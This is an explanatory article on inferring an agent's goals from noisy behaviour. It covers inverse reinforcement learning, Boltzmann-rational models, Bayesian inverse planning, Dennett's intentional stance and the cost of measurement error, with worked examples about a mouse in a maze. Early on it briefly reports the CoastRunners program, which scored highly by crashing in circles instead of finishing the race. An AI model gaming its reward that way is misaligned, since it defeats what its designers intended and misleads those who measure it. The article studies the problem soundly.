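# Inferring an agent's goals from noisy behaviour, and whether unpredictability is a sign of agency

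## What is observed, what is inferred and where noise enters

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a system is trying to achieve from a record of what it has done. The system can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The observer sees its behaviour but not its goal. Inference is harder because systems don't always take the best action for their goals and observers don't always record correctly what happened. A mistake can look just like the pursuit of a different goal.

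One reason computer scientists want to infer goals from behaviour is that a programmer who writes a machine's goal by hand may write the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because crashing round in circles earned it a high score. One remedy is to have the machine infer the goal from what people do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. People can also infer a machine's goals from what it does. Philosophers worry instead about what entitles anyone to say that a thing has goals.

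### From a goal to a record

A mouse runs down a corridor to a junction, with cheese at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. It wants one of the two, the same one all day, and an observer records whether it turns left or right on each run. Reaching what it wants is worth +1 to the mouse, and reaching the other is worth −1. The mouse turns toward what it wants with probability 0.8.

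The numbers +1 and −1 form a reward function, which represents the goal formally by giving each situation or action a number for how well it serves that goal. This mouse's average reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per run, compared with 1 for a mouse that makes no mistakes.

In the literature, the planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann include in it everything about the system's competence, including its biases. The planner produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a mouse that wants cheese, the policy at the junction is to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann work with policies that contain no randomness. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) also allows planners that produce random policies, such as the mouse's.

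The observer sees only a history, the sequence of situations the system was in and the actions it took, and must infer the policy from it. Ten runs of a mouse might go left, left, right, left, left, left, left, right, left, left, which is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. A mouse that goes left with probability 0.8 has only about a 30% chance of going left exactly eight times in ten runs, so ten runs give a rough estimate of its policy.

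Theorists often deliberately set this difficulty aside. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) does the same, with an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. This assumption lets theorists ask whether a goal is identifiable, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of a stated kind. Watching the mouse for longer won't help if its goal isn't identifiable. Even if the goal is identifiable, the number of runs needed to recover it still has to be worked out.

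### Where the randomness comes in

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models the path from goal to observation as a sequence of probabilistic steps, so chance can affect any of them. The agent has a goal, forms a plan to reach it and revises the plan as it goes. It picks an action from the plan, the world moves to a new state, and the observer gets a reading of that state, which may be wrong.

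Action noise, such as the mouse's 0.2, is the departure of the system's own actions from those that would best serve its goal. In the simplest version, which *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) includes, the agent usually carries out the action it intended but with some small probability does something random instead. Other mistakes are less random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats an agent that acts on a running estimate of the reward, which only gradually approaches the truth. A mouse new to the maze that wrongly expects cheese on the right will keep making the same mistake, and a model of random slips describes that badly. The world can also add randomness, as when a loose floor panel tips the mouse into the arm it was trying to avoid.

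Measurement noise is error in the observer's record of what happened. *Modeling the Mistakes* gives it a separate probability, the chance that any yes-or-no fact about the world is flipped when the observer receives it. If a mouse that wants cheese goes left with probability 0.8, and the observer writes down the wrong arm one time in ten, the observer will record left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A slightly clumsier mouse with a perfect observer would produce the same 0.74, so the observer can't distinguish the two situations from the left-right tally alone.

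The observer's ignorance of the goal also makes the mouse harder to predict, although it changes nothing about the mouse or the notebook. An observer who thinks cheese and water are equally likely goals must expect a left turn on the first run with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A colleague who knows that the mouse wants cheese expects one with probability 0.8. Further runs will reduce the observer's ignorance but won't make the mouse less clumsy.

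### Putting numbers on a fallible mouse

The figure of 0.8 comes from a formula used in much of this literature. A soft-optimal, or Boltzmann-rational, policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action's value is the reward it brings plus any later reward it leads to. The run ends at the junction, so the values here are +1 and −1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = ln 2, the arm the mouse wants gets weight exp(ln 2) = 2 and the other arm gets exp(−ln 2) = ½, so the mouse chooses the arm it wants with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

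The mouse's accuracy depends on β. It is right half the time at β = 0, 88% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 2, and its mistakes disappear as β grows without limit. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) calls β an "inverse temperature", while *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a temperature. The quantity is the same in both papers, and a higher β means less randomness. *Partial Identifiability* describes the model as a form of noisy optimality, in which every action has some chance of being taken and better actions have a higher chance.

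*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a cruder model, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the rest. With ε = 0.2, a mouse that follows this model behaves at the junction exactly as the soft-optimal one does, but the two differ when the rewards change. If the rewards are halved, to +½ and −½, the soft-optimal mouse takes the best action only 2/3 of the time. If they are doubled, to +2 and −2, it does so 16/17 of the time, or about 94%. The cruder mouse stays at 80% throughout. An observer who picks one of these models is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, either that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise or that their rate stays the same.

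Both models may be wrong about real creatures. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* argues that the mismatch between the soft-optimal model and actual human behaviour holds back the algorithms that let robots work with people. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that people depart from rationality systematically, and that treating a repeated error as noise distorts the inference.

Given a model of mistakes, the observer can compute a likelihood, which is the probability of the actions if the agent has a particular goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) does this for animated characters, using the soft-optimal formula. Suppose the mouse goes left, left, right. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if it wants cheese and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it wants water, so these actions are four times as probable if it wants cheese. The likelihoods aren't the probabilities of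 the two goals, and they don't add up to 1.

Log-loss measures how badly a single prediction went. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. An observer who expected a left turn with probability 0.8 has a log-loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the mouse goes left and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 if it goes right. Log-loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when its base is 2; one bit is 0.693 nats. The log-losses over a history add up to minus the logarithm of the history's likelihood, so the total log-loss and the likelihood can each be calculated from the other.

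Entropy is the average log-loss of an observer who knows the policy exactly. For the mouse it is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats, compared with 0.693 for a fair coin. An observer who knows only the policy cannot average a loss below 0.500 nats. This minimum loss is the mouse's residual unpredictability, the prediction error that remains with the best available model.

An observer can easily do worse than the floor. One who doesn't yet know what the mouse wants starts at a log-loss of 0.693, and the extra 0.193 comes from not knowing the goal. Overconfidence also raises the loss. An observer who knows the goal but puts the chance of a left turn at 0.95 averages 0.640. A high log-loss may therefore come from an erratic system or from an observer with a poor model of a fairly steady one.

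### Stones, thermostats and chess computers

So far we have assumed that the mouse has a goal. *Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, asks when it makes sense to assume one. Its main case is a chess-playing computer whose next move an opponent wants to predict. The opponent could take what Dennett called the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the machine's physical state forward, which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. The opponent could instead take the design stance, which means following the program and trusting the machine to run it properly, but even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for that. The remaining option, the intentional stance, is to work out the most rational move, given the aim of winning and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett also describes a mouse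 that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its training.

Orseau and colleagues order three of Dennett's examples by how much the intentional stance helps. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The stance helps most with the game-playing computer. Orseau and colleagues use the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network proposes moves and plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary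 numbers, while its goal, to win at Go, fits in a few words.

They call a system a device if they describe it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if they describe it by what it optimises. They then compute the probability that a given system is one or the other. McGregor and colleagues, who also start from Dennett, would object that a mechanical description and a goal-based one are two explanations of the same system's behaviour, and so can't be rival hypotheses about what kind of thing it is.

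The intentional stance seldom yields an exact prediction, and Dennett didn't think it had to. In *True Believers* (1981) he points out that the rules of chess usually leave a player a great many options, of which about six are worth considering. If thirty moves are legal and six are sensible, and the moves in each group are equally likely, then assuming that the opponent wants to win cuts the entropy of the next move from ln 30 = 3.4 nats to ln 6 = 1.8 nats.

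### Which goal, whether any, and in what kind of system

An observer of the mouse might ask whether it wants cheese or water. This is the usual question in inverse reinforcement learning, and it assumes that the mouse wants something. Orseau and colleagues note that a method can infer a person's intentions from their actions without settling whether to class a system as an agent.

Suppose a toymaker builds a clockwork mouse that turns left with probability 0.8 because of the way its wheels are set. It produces the same histories as the real mouse, with the same likelihoods, so a method that can only choose between "cheese" and "water" will conclude that the toy's goal is cheese. The entropy is 0.500 nats for both, so unpredictability doesn't distinguish them either. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to the situation to see how behaviour responds, would distinguish them. If we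 swap the cheese and the water, the real mouse (if it can smell the swap) now goes left with probability 0.2, while the toy still goes left with probability 0.8.

Whether a system has a goal at all is therefore a separate question, and it's easy to say yes too readily. Dennett warns against this in *True Believers*, using the example of the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it would behave just as predicted. But everybody already knew it would stay put, so the goal added no predictive power. Goal-directedness, the degree to which supposing a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, is meant to capture what the lectern lacks. Some people instead treat leftover unpredictability as a sign of agency. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects that test for free will and asks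 whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent with a capacity for choice.

A method that works on mice may still fail on a trained neural network. With an animal, the observer has a good idea of the candidate goals, such as cheese or water, before the first run. Dennett grounds the assumption of good design in natural selection, which gives some assurance that a creature will mostly do what serves its survival and reproduction. Training may or may not have given a network anything like a goal, and the observer has no similar short list of candidates. However, researchers can rerun a network from exactly the same starting point, or change its internals and observe the effect, more easily than they could with a mouse.

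People also disagree about what would count as an answer. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, defends the intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of large language models. Someone could accept that and still deny that the models have goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* contrasts Dennett's view, on which predictive success decides when to attribute mental states, with realism. Most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who require the right internal states with the right contents. For a realist, good predictions of a network's outputs can't settle whether it has goals, and its internal states have to be examined. Internal organisation matters to Dennett too. He argues that only a system with a suitably rich internal organisation could remain predictable across many different situations by attributing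 mental states to it.

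## From observed actions to probabilities over goals

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) originally stated the problem as extracting the reward function behind a record of optimal behaviour. They thought a machine could learn a skill by recovering an expert's reward function, and a scientist could find out what a natural system is optimising. A reward function fits if it makes the observed policy optimal, so that no other action would have served the agent better in any situation. Many reward functions usually fit, so Ng and Russell add criteria for choosing among them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

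Requiring behaviour to be optimal causes problems when a mouse makes mistakes. If the mouse turns left on seven runs and right on three, both turns can be optimal only under reward functions that give the two arms equal value. Those reward functions are wrong for a mouse that wants cheese and sometimes slips. Bayesian goal inference avoids this problem by calculating how probable the behaviour is under each goal, instead of requiring it to be optimal.

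### Planning in reverse

An observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions by running the agent's planning backwards, which researchers call inverse planning. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* sets out the method using the example of an animated mouse looking for cheese.

The observer first lists candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any actions are observed. Equal priors are a common choice, but *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives goals near the agent higher priors than distant ones. A goal that isn't on the list gets no probability, however well it would explain the actions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this limit by using the observed actions to generate new candidates. In a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks, for example,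 an *i* on top of an *n* suggests "pink".

Next the observer solves the planning problem separately for each goal. In a maze this means working out, for every square, how good each move would be if the mouse wanted the cheese, and then doing it all again for the water. The soft-optimal formula turns these values into move probabilities, whose product is the likelihood of the record under each goal. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior:

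P(goal | actions, environment) = P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all the goals on the list, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the mouse goes left, toward the cheese, on 7 of 10 runs, and the priors are equal. If it wants cheese, the likelihood of the record is 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.00168. If it wants water, the likelihood is 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ = 0.0000066. The priors cancel, so the odds for cheese over water are

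(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = 4⁷⁻³ = 256 to 1,

and the probability that the mouse wants cheese is 256/257, or 99.6%.

Each left turn multiplies the odds by 4 and each right turn divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two tallies matters. Four left turns in a row would also give odds of 256 to 1, and so would 52 left turns out of 100. But a mouse that goes toward what it wants 80% of the time would almost never split its runs 52 to 48, so a sensible observer who saw that split would start to doubt the 80%. The calculation can't reflect that doubt because the observer fixed β in advance.

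### Guessing β wrong

For any β, the odds are exp(2β × (left turns − right turns)), so β sets how much each turn counts as evidence. The same ten runs give very different odds depending on the β the observer assumes.

| Assumed β | Assumed accuracy of the mouse | Odds for cheese after 7 left, 3 right | Probability of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 67% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
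| 0.69 | 80% | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 1.39 | 94% | 65,536 to 1 | 99.998% |

If the mouse's true accuracy is 67% but the observer assumes 80%, the observer will be overconfident. The mouse will have wanted water on one in 17 of the days that end seven to three, while the observer expects one in 257.

In this example, the runs favour cheese for every β above 0, so a wrong guess about β affects only the observer's confidence. With unequal priors, it can also change which goal seems more likely. Suppose the observer initially thought water was 100 times as likely as cheese. If the runs gave odds of 256 to 1 for cheese, cheese would end up 2.56 times as likely as water. If they gave odds of 16 to 1, water would still be 6.25 times as likely as cheese.

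The odds also can't be used to detect that β is too high. A mouse with 80% accuracy makes exactly three mistakes in ten runs about 20% of the time, and a mouse with 94% accuracy does so only 1.6% of the time. The second assumption fits the record much worse, yet it produces more extreme odds, because the odds only compare the two goals. If β grows without limit, the record becomes impossible under both goals and the formula gives no answer.

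An observer who doesn't know β can treat it as another unknown. The value that best fits the ten runs corresponds to an accuracy of 70% and gives odds of about 30 to 1. If the observer instead considers every accuracy between 50% and 100% equally likely and averages over them, the odds are only about 8 to 1. The original odds of 256 to 1 were so high mostly because the observer knew the mouse's accuracy in advance.

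### People watching aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. They showed 16 volunteers at MIT animations of a circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They told the volunteers that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

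The researchers compared the average ratings with the probabilities from several models. One model gave the alien a single fixed goal. Another allowed the goal to change after any move, with probability γ. A third kept the final goal fixed but allowed a subgoal, a square the alien wanted to visit on the way. For comparison, they included a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last move.

In a second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 volunteers watched up to four complete journeys to a visible goal, then judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

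| What people judged | One fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does nearly as well as the changing-goals model on the first task, because on most paths the last move and the whole path point to the same goal. They differ in some animations where the alien walked around the wall despite a gap in it, and then made a move that suited A and B equally. Volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb uses only the last move, so it gives A and B about the same rating.

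The correlations measure how closely the method agrees with people. The researchers drew the paths, so there was no independent fact about what the alien wanted, and the instructions had already established that it wanted something. A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence about how people interpret movement in a simple maze, but much weaker evidence that the method would find a real agent's goals.

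### Mistaking a change of mind for noise

The fixed-goal model fails most clearly when the alien changes direction. On one path the alien went around the wall, which suggested A, and then turned toward B. The volunteers immediately switched their guess to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability because all the earlier moves counted against B.

The same thing happens with the mouse if it can change its mind between runs. Suppose it goes left five times and then starts going right. An observer who assumes a fixed goal has odds of 1,024 to 1 for cheese after the fifth run. Two right turns reduce the odds to 64 to 1, and water becomes the more likely goal only after six.

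Now suppose a second observer allows a 10% chance that the mouse changes its goal between one run and the next. Before each new observation, this observer shifts some probability from each goal to the others, following the update rule in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007). The observer gives cheese a probability of 96% after five left turns, 63% after the first right turn and 27% after the second. Older observations count for less, so the observer can notice that the mouse's goal has changed.

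If the mouse goes right five times in all, the tallies are equal and the fixed-goal observer can't choose between cheese and water. When this observer adjusts β to fit the record, the best value is 0, which means the mouse might as well be tossing a coin, and the record has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The second observer can explain the record without any mistakes by the mouse, which wanted cheese at first and switched to water after the fifth run. With β still at ln 2, the probability of that whole sequence of goals and runs, including the switch, is 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 430, which is higher than the probability of the record under coin tossing.

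The maze experiments show the same pattern. In the first 2009 experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goals model with β at 2.0. The fixed-goal model could explain detours and turns only as randomness. Adjusting β didn't make it fit as well as the changing-goals model. In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.25 to 4, and the fixed-goal model's correlation with people's judgements of the current goal stayed between 0.78 and 0.83. The correlation for a changing-goals model with γ at 0.25 was between 0.92 and 0.98 over the same range.

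The fixed-goal model matches people's judgments even less well when they look back over a whole path. It has to give the same answer for every point on the path, although people think the alien wanted different things at different times. The subgoal model also keeps the final goal fixed, and its correlation on this task is almost as low.

An observer can also read too much into noise, since any stagger can be explained as deliberate by assuming enough subgoals or changes of goal. Bayes' rule partly guards against this, because a more complicated explanation has a lower prior probability and must fit the actions better to make up for it. In the earlier study with the animated mouse, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a mouse running to its cheese from different starting places. In one condition, every path also passed through the same unmarked spot, even when that meant a detour. After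 one run, people still expected the direct route next time, but with each further run they became more confident that the mouse would pass through the spot. The same detour from several starting places is harder to explain as an accident than a single detour is.

The third experiment of 2009 used the same idea, which explains why the changing-goals model reached only 0.54 there. That model treats a detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes instead of another visit to the same spot. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. No model in the study did best on all three tasks, so an observer also has to decide which kinds of goal to allow.

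### Mistakes that come from poor planning

People who lock themselves out of the house still want to get back in, but they failed to think ahead. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes this kind of mistake, because the model assumes that the agent knows the full value of every action and that the worst errors are the least likely. An observer who uses the model will therefore take a disastrous error as strong evidence that the agent wanted something else.

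*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* replaces this agent with one that plans a little at a time. The agent searches ahead until it uses up a budget that varies at random, then carries out the partial plan it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it searches again. The search is noisy, so the agent sometimes explores an unpromising option. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* combines this planner with random slips and temporary confusion about the goal.

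The second paper tested the combined model against people's judgements. In one experiment, 18 people watched an agent in a maze where it needed keys to reach one of three coloured gems. On one path, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, and got stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The limited-planning model also favoured the red gem at that point. The soft-optimal model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, which the agent could still reach without a key. Over all 16 paths, the limited-planning model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87, the highest of the models tested.

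Confused goals mattered in a second experiment, where 27 people watched an agent spell one of five known words with blocks. When the agent stacked "paer", people concluded it meant "pear". The soft-optimal model gave a higher probability to words such as "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves.

The extra detail doesn't always help. In the gem maze, models with action noise alone did slightly better on paths where the agent took a few false steps and corrected itself. In the spelling game, the soft-optimal model did well even on planning mistakes, and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* suggests that this was because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. A model with a single β can account for small errors that the agent soon corrects, but it does worse with errors that last or that the agent can't undo.

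The richer model makes exact inference intractable, because the observer would have to sum over every plan the agent might have had in mind. Both papers approximate the answer with a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. The observer extends the guesses as new actions arrive and gives more weight to those that match the actions. The experiments with people used 300 guesses in the gem maze and 500 in the spelling game, and averaged the results of ten runs.

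This can still take much less computation than using a single β, because the observer does not have to solve the whole planning problem for every goal in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference* compared the two methods in four simulated worlds. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and the average computing time per step.

| World | Possible situations | Single β | Limited planning |
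|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 92%, 0.16 s | 67%, 2.55 s |
| Keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 33%, 154 s | 74%, 0.86 s |
| Spelling with blocks | about 10⁵ | 56%, 64 s | 91%, 4.2 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | about 10³⁰ | 5%, 1,069 s | 87%, 28 s |

In the small taxi world, the single-β method is faster and more accurate. In the keys and servers worlds it does no better than chance, mainly because its planning step doesn't converge, so those results are weak evidence about whether its model of mistakes is wrong. To separate the two problems, the researchers gave the method the observed paths in advance so that it could focus its planning on the situations that mattered. It then ranked the true goal first in 80% of cases with the gems, 96% with the blocks and 100% with the servers, beating limited planning in all three.

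On this measure, the main advantage of limited planning is that it makes the observer's computation feasible. It still gave the true goal a higher probability in those three worlds, and it matched people better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.51 in a pilot with eight people. The test paths somewhat favoured it because its own model of planning had generated the imperfect ones. On paths from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

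### Estimating rationality from past behaviour

In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) use an approach that needs less computation. They keep a single β but adjust it according to how sensibly the agent has behaved so far.

Masters and Sardina start from a widely used formula by Ramirez and Geffner, which scores each goal by its cost difference, the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observed actions minus the lowest cost of a plan that leaves out at least one of them. They found that with a fixed β, aimless behaviour can raise the probability the formula gives to the leading goal. In one of their examples, an agent sets off toward one of three goals and then walks in loops, returning repeatedly to the same square. The loops favour none of the goals, yet with β at 0.1 the probability of the leading goal rises from 0.42 on the first visit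 to 0.48 on the tenth. The S-shaped curve in the formula causes this increase, so they replace the curve with a plain exponential, exp(−β × cost difference).

They then calculate a rationality measure. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan from the start by the cost of the best plan that includes everything the agent has done, and they take the largest ratio. An agent that has wasted no effort on the way to some goal scores 1. If the best plan for a goal was 10 steps and the agent's wandering has stretched it to 20, the ratio for that goal is 0.5. They set β to the largest ratio raised to a chosen power, so with a power of 2, a score of 0.5 gives β = 0.25.

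With this adjustment, the probability of the looping agent's leading goal falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, close to the one third an observer would assign with no information. The adjustment changes the observer's confidence but ranks the goals in the same order as the original formula. For each goal, the observer must also find the optimal plan from the start, but can do this once and store the answer because that plan doesn't depend on what the agent does. Masters and Sardina suggest that an observer could also use the score in later encounters with the same agent, or as a warning that someone may be acting deceptively.

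An observer can't tell from a low score alone why the agent's path was inefficient. Suppose a mouse starts at a junction with cheese five steps to the left and water five steps to the right. It runs to the water, drinks, and returns to the junction on its way to the cheese. The best plan that includes these ten steps is 15 steps long for either goal, compared with 5 at the start. The mouse scores one third, and with a power of 2, β falls to 0.11. If the observer had listed "water, then cheese" as a candidate goal, the same ten steps would have counted as perfectly efficient.

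## What measurement noise costs

So far the observer has known which way the mouse turned on every run. Now suppose the observer leaves the room and relies on a camera, which records the wrong arm with probability e. A record points to the mouse's true goal if the mouse turned toward the goal and the camera worked, or if the mouse slipped and the camera also got it wrong. The probability of such a record is

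q = 0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e.

Each record multiplies the odds for the true goal by q/(1 − q) with probability q, and otherwise divides them by the same amount. The log odds therefore rise on average by (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) nats per record. An observer who starts with even odds needs ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats to reach 99 to 1.

| Camera error e | Records that point to the goal, q | Odds from one record | Average gain per record | Records needed for 99 to 1, on average |
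|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.83 nats | 6 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 2.8 to 1 | 0.50 nats | 10 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.12 nats | 40 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.03 nats | 159 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

A camera that is wrong one time in ten loses about 40% of the information. As the error rate e approaches 0.5, the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², so halving the distance between e and 0.5 roughly quadruples that number. At e = 0.45, the observer needs 638 records.

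The observer can also misread the situation. Suppose someone shuffles the cheese and the water before each run, and the observer gets their positions wrong one time in ten. This has the same effect as recording the turn wrongly. If the camera also records one turn in ten wrongly, exactly one of the two errors occurs on 18% of runs and reverses the meaning of the record, so the observer needs about 15 runs.

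A camera that is always wrong would be as useful as a perfect one if the observer knew it was always wrong. To infer the mouse's goal, the observer must at least know whether the camera's error rate e is above or below 0.5. Otherwise, if the camera shows 74% left turns, the observer can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese and the camera is wrong 10% of the time, or the mouse wants water and the camera is wrong 90% of the time.

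### A careless mouse or a bad camera

The mouse's accuracy and the camera's error rate affect the records only through q, so a tally of turns can't separate the mouse's slips from recording errors. A rate of 74% also fits a 90% accurate mouse with a camera that errs 20% of the time, or a perfect mouse with a camera that errs 26% of the time. Any given sequence of records has the same probability under all of these pairs, so neither the order of the records nor a longer recording will help.

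Ignoring the camera's errors does little harm to an observer who only wants to know the goal and estimates β from a long recording. The estimate will be ½ ln(0.74/0.26) = 0.52 instead of the true 0.69, because the observer attributes the camera's errors to the mouse. (At e = 0.3 it would be 0.24.) But the odds on cheese against water will be correct, since they depend only on q. An observer who already knows that the mouse is 80% accurate, and trusts the camera, does worse. After seven recorded left turns and three right, this observer will give odds of 256 to 1 for cheese, when the correct odds are only 66 to 1.

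An observer with the wrong β will make wrong predictions when the situation changes. If the rewards double, a soft-optimal mouse with β = 0.69 chooses correctly 94% of the time, but an observer who believes that β is 0.52 expects 89%. The camera will record 85%. This discrepancy helps separate the camera's errors from the mouse's, because higher stakes make the mouse more careful but don't make the camera more accurate. However large the rewards become, the recorded rate can't rise above 90%, because the camera gets 10% of choices wrong. This method works only if the mouse makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If it slips 20% of the time whatever the reward, the recorded rate will stay at 74%.

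A second camera is a safer way to separate the two kinds of noise. If both cameras err independently with probability e, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of 2e(1 − e). The mouse's own slips never make them disagree. At e = 0.1 the rate is 18%, and the observer can work backwards from it:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.18)) / 2 = 0.1,

taking the solution below 0.5. The mouse's accuracy is then (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The estimate needs a fair number of runs. In 100 runs the number of disagreements will typically be between 14 and 22, which puts e somewhere between 0.08 and 0.13. The second camera also speeds up the inference about the goal, from ten runs to eight for odds of 99 to 1.

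The two cameras' errors have to be independent. If both cameras film through the same dirty window and always make the same errors, their recordings will never differ, and the observer will conclude that the cameras are perfect and the mouse is careless.

Economists can check shopping data against a second record of the same purchases. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, describe a study by Einav and colleagues that compared what American households reported buying with a retailer's records. The quantities matched exactly in about 90% of cases, but the prices matched in only about half.

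The observer can also test the camera on behaviour that is already known, for instance by pushing a toy mouse down the left arm a hundred times and counting the wrong records. Kurtz-David and colleagues ran a similar test with people, asking them to click on a given point on a screen, so that any miss was an error of the hand and not a choice. Aguiar and Kashaev analysed these misses for 23 participants over 27 trials and found that they averaged about zero.

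### Errors that more data won't remove

So far the camera has been equally unreliable in both arms. Suppose instead that glare in the left arm makes it record half of all left turns as right turns, while it records right turns perfectly. A mouse that wants cheese still goes left 80% of the time, but only 40% of the records say left. An observer who doesn't know about the glare will conclude that the mouse wants water. After 100 runs, with 40 records of left and 60 of right, the usual calculation at 4 to 1 per run gives odds of about a trillion to one for the wrong goal, and another hundred runs would increase those odds.

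An observer who knows about the glare can infer the mouse's goal from the same records. A mouse that wanted water would be recorded going left only 10% of the time, so a rate of 40% is strong evidence that this mouse wants cheese. The glare removes some information, but the serious error comes from using the wrong model of the camera.

Missing records can mislead an observer in the same way. If the camera switches off at random, the observer just has fewer runs to learn from. But suppose a shelf hides 90% of right turns but no left turns, and a mouse that wants water turns right on 80% of its runs. The camera then records right turns on 8% of all runs and left turns on 20%. Left turns make up 71% of the recorded runs, so an observer who ignores the missing runs will again infer the wrong goal.

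The observer can correct the bias by treating each gap as an observation. An observer who knows about the shelf, and knows that a run took place, can tell that the mouse went right. This requires knowing how likely each turn was to go unseen, not just when the gaps occurred. If the observer instead fills each gap by adding the probabilities of the two turns, the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 whichever goal the mouse has, so the gap has no effect and the bias remains.

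### Robots that learn from bad recordings

A robot watching another agent usually misses some of its behaviour and misreads some of the rest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) had a robot try to slip past another robot that patrolled a corridor. The intruder hid in a side room, where it mostly couldn't see the patroller but could hear it. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so loudness gives a rough position, and changes in loudness suggest which way the patroller is moving.

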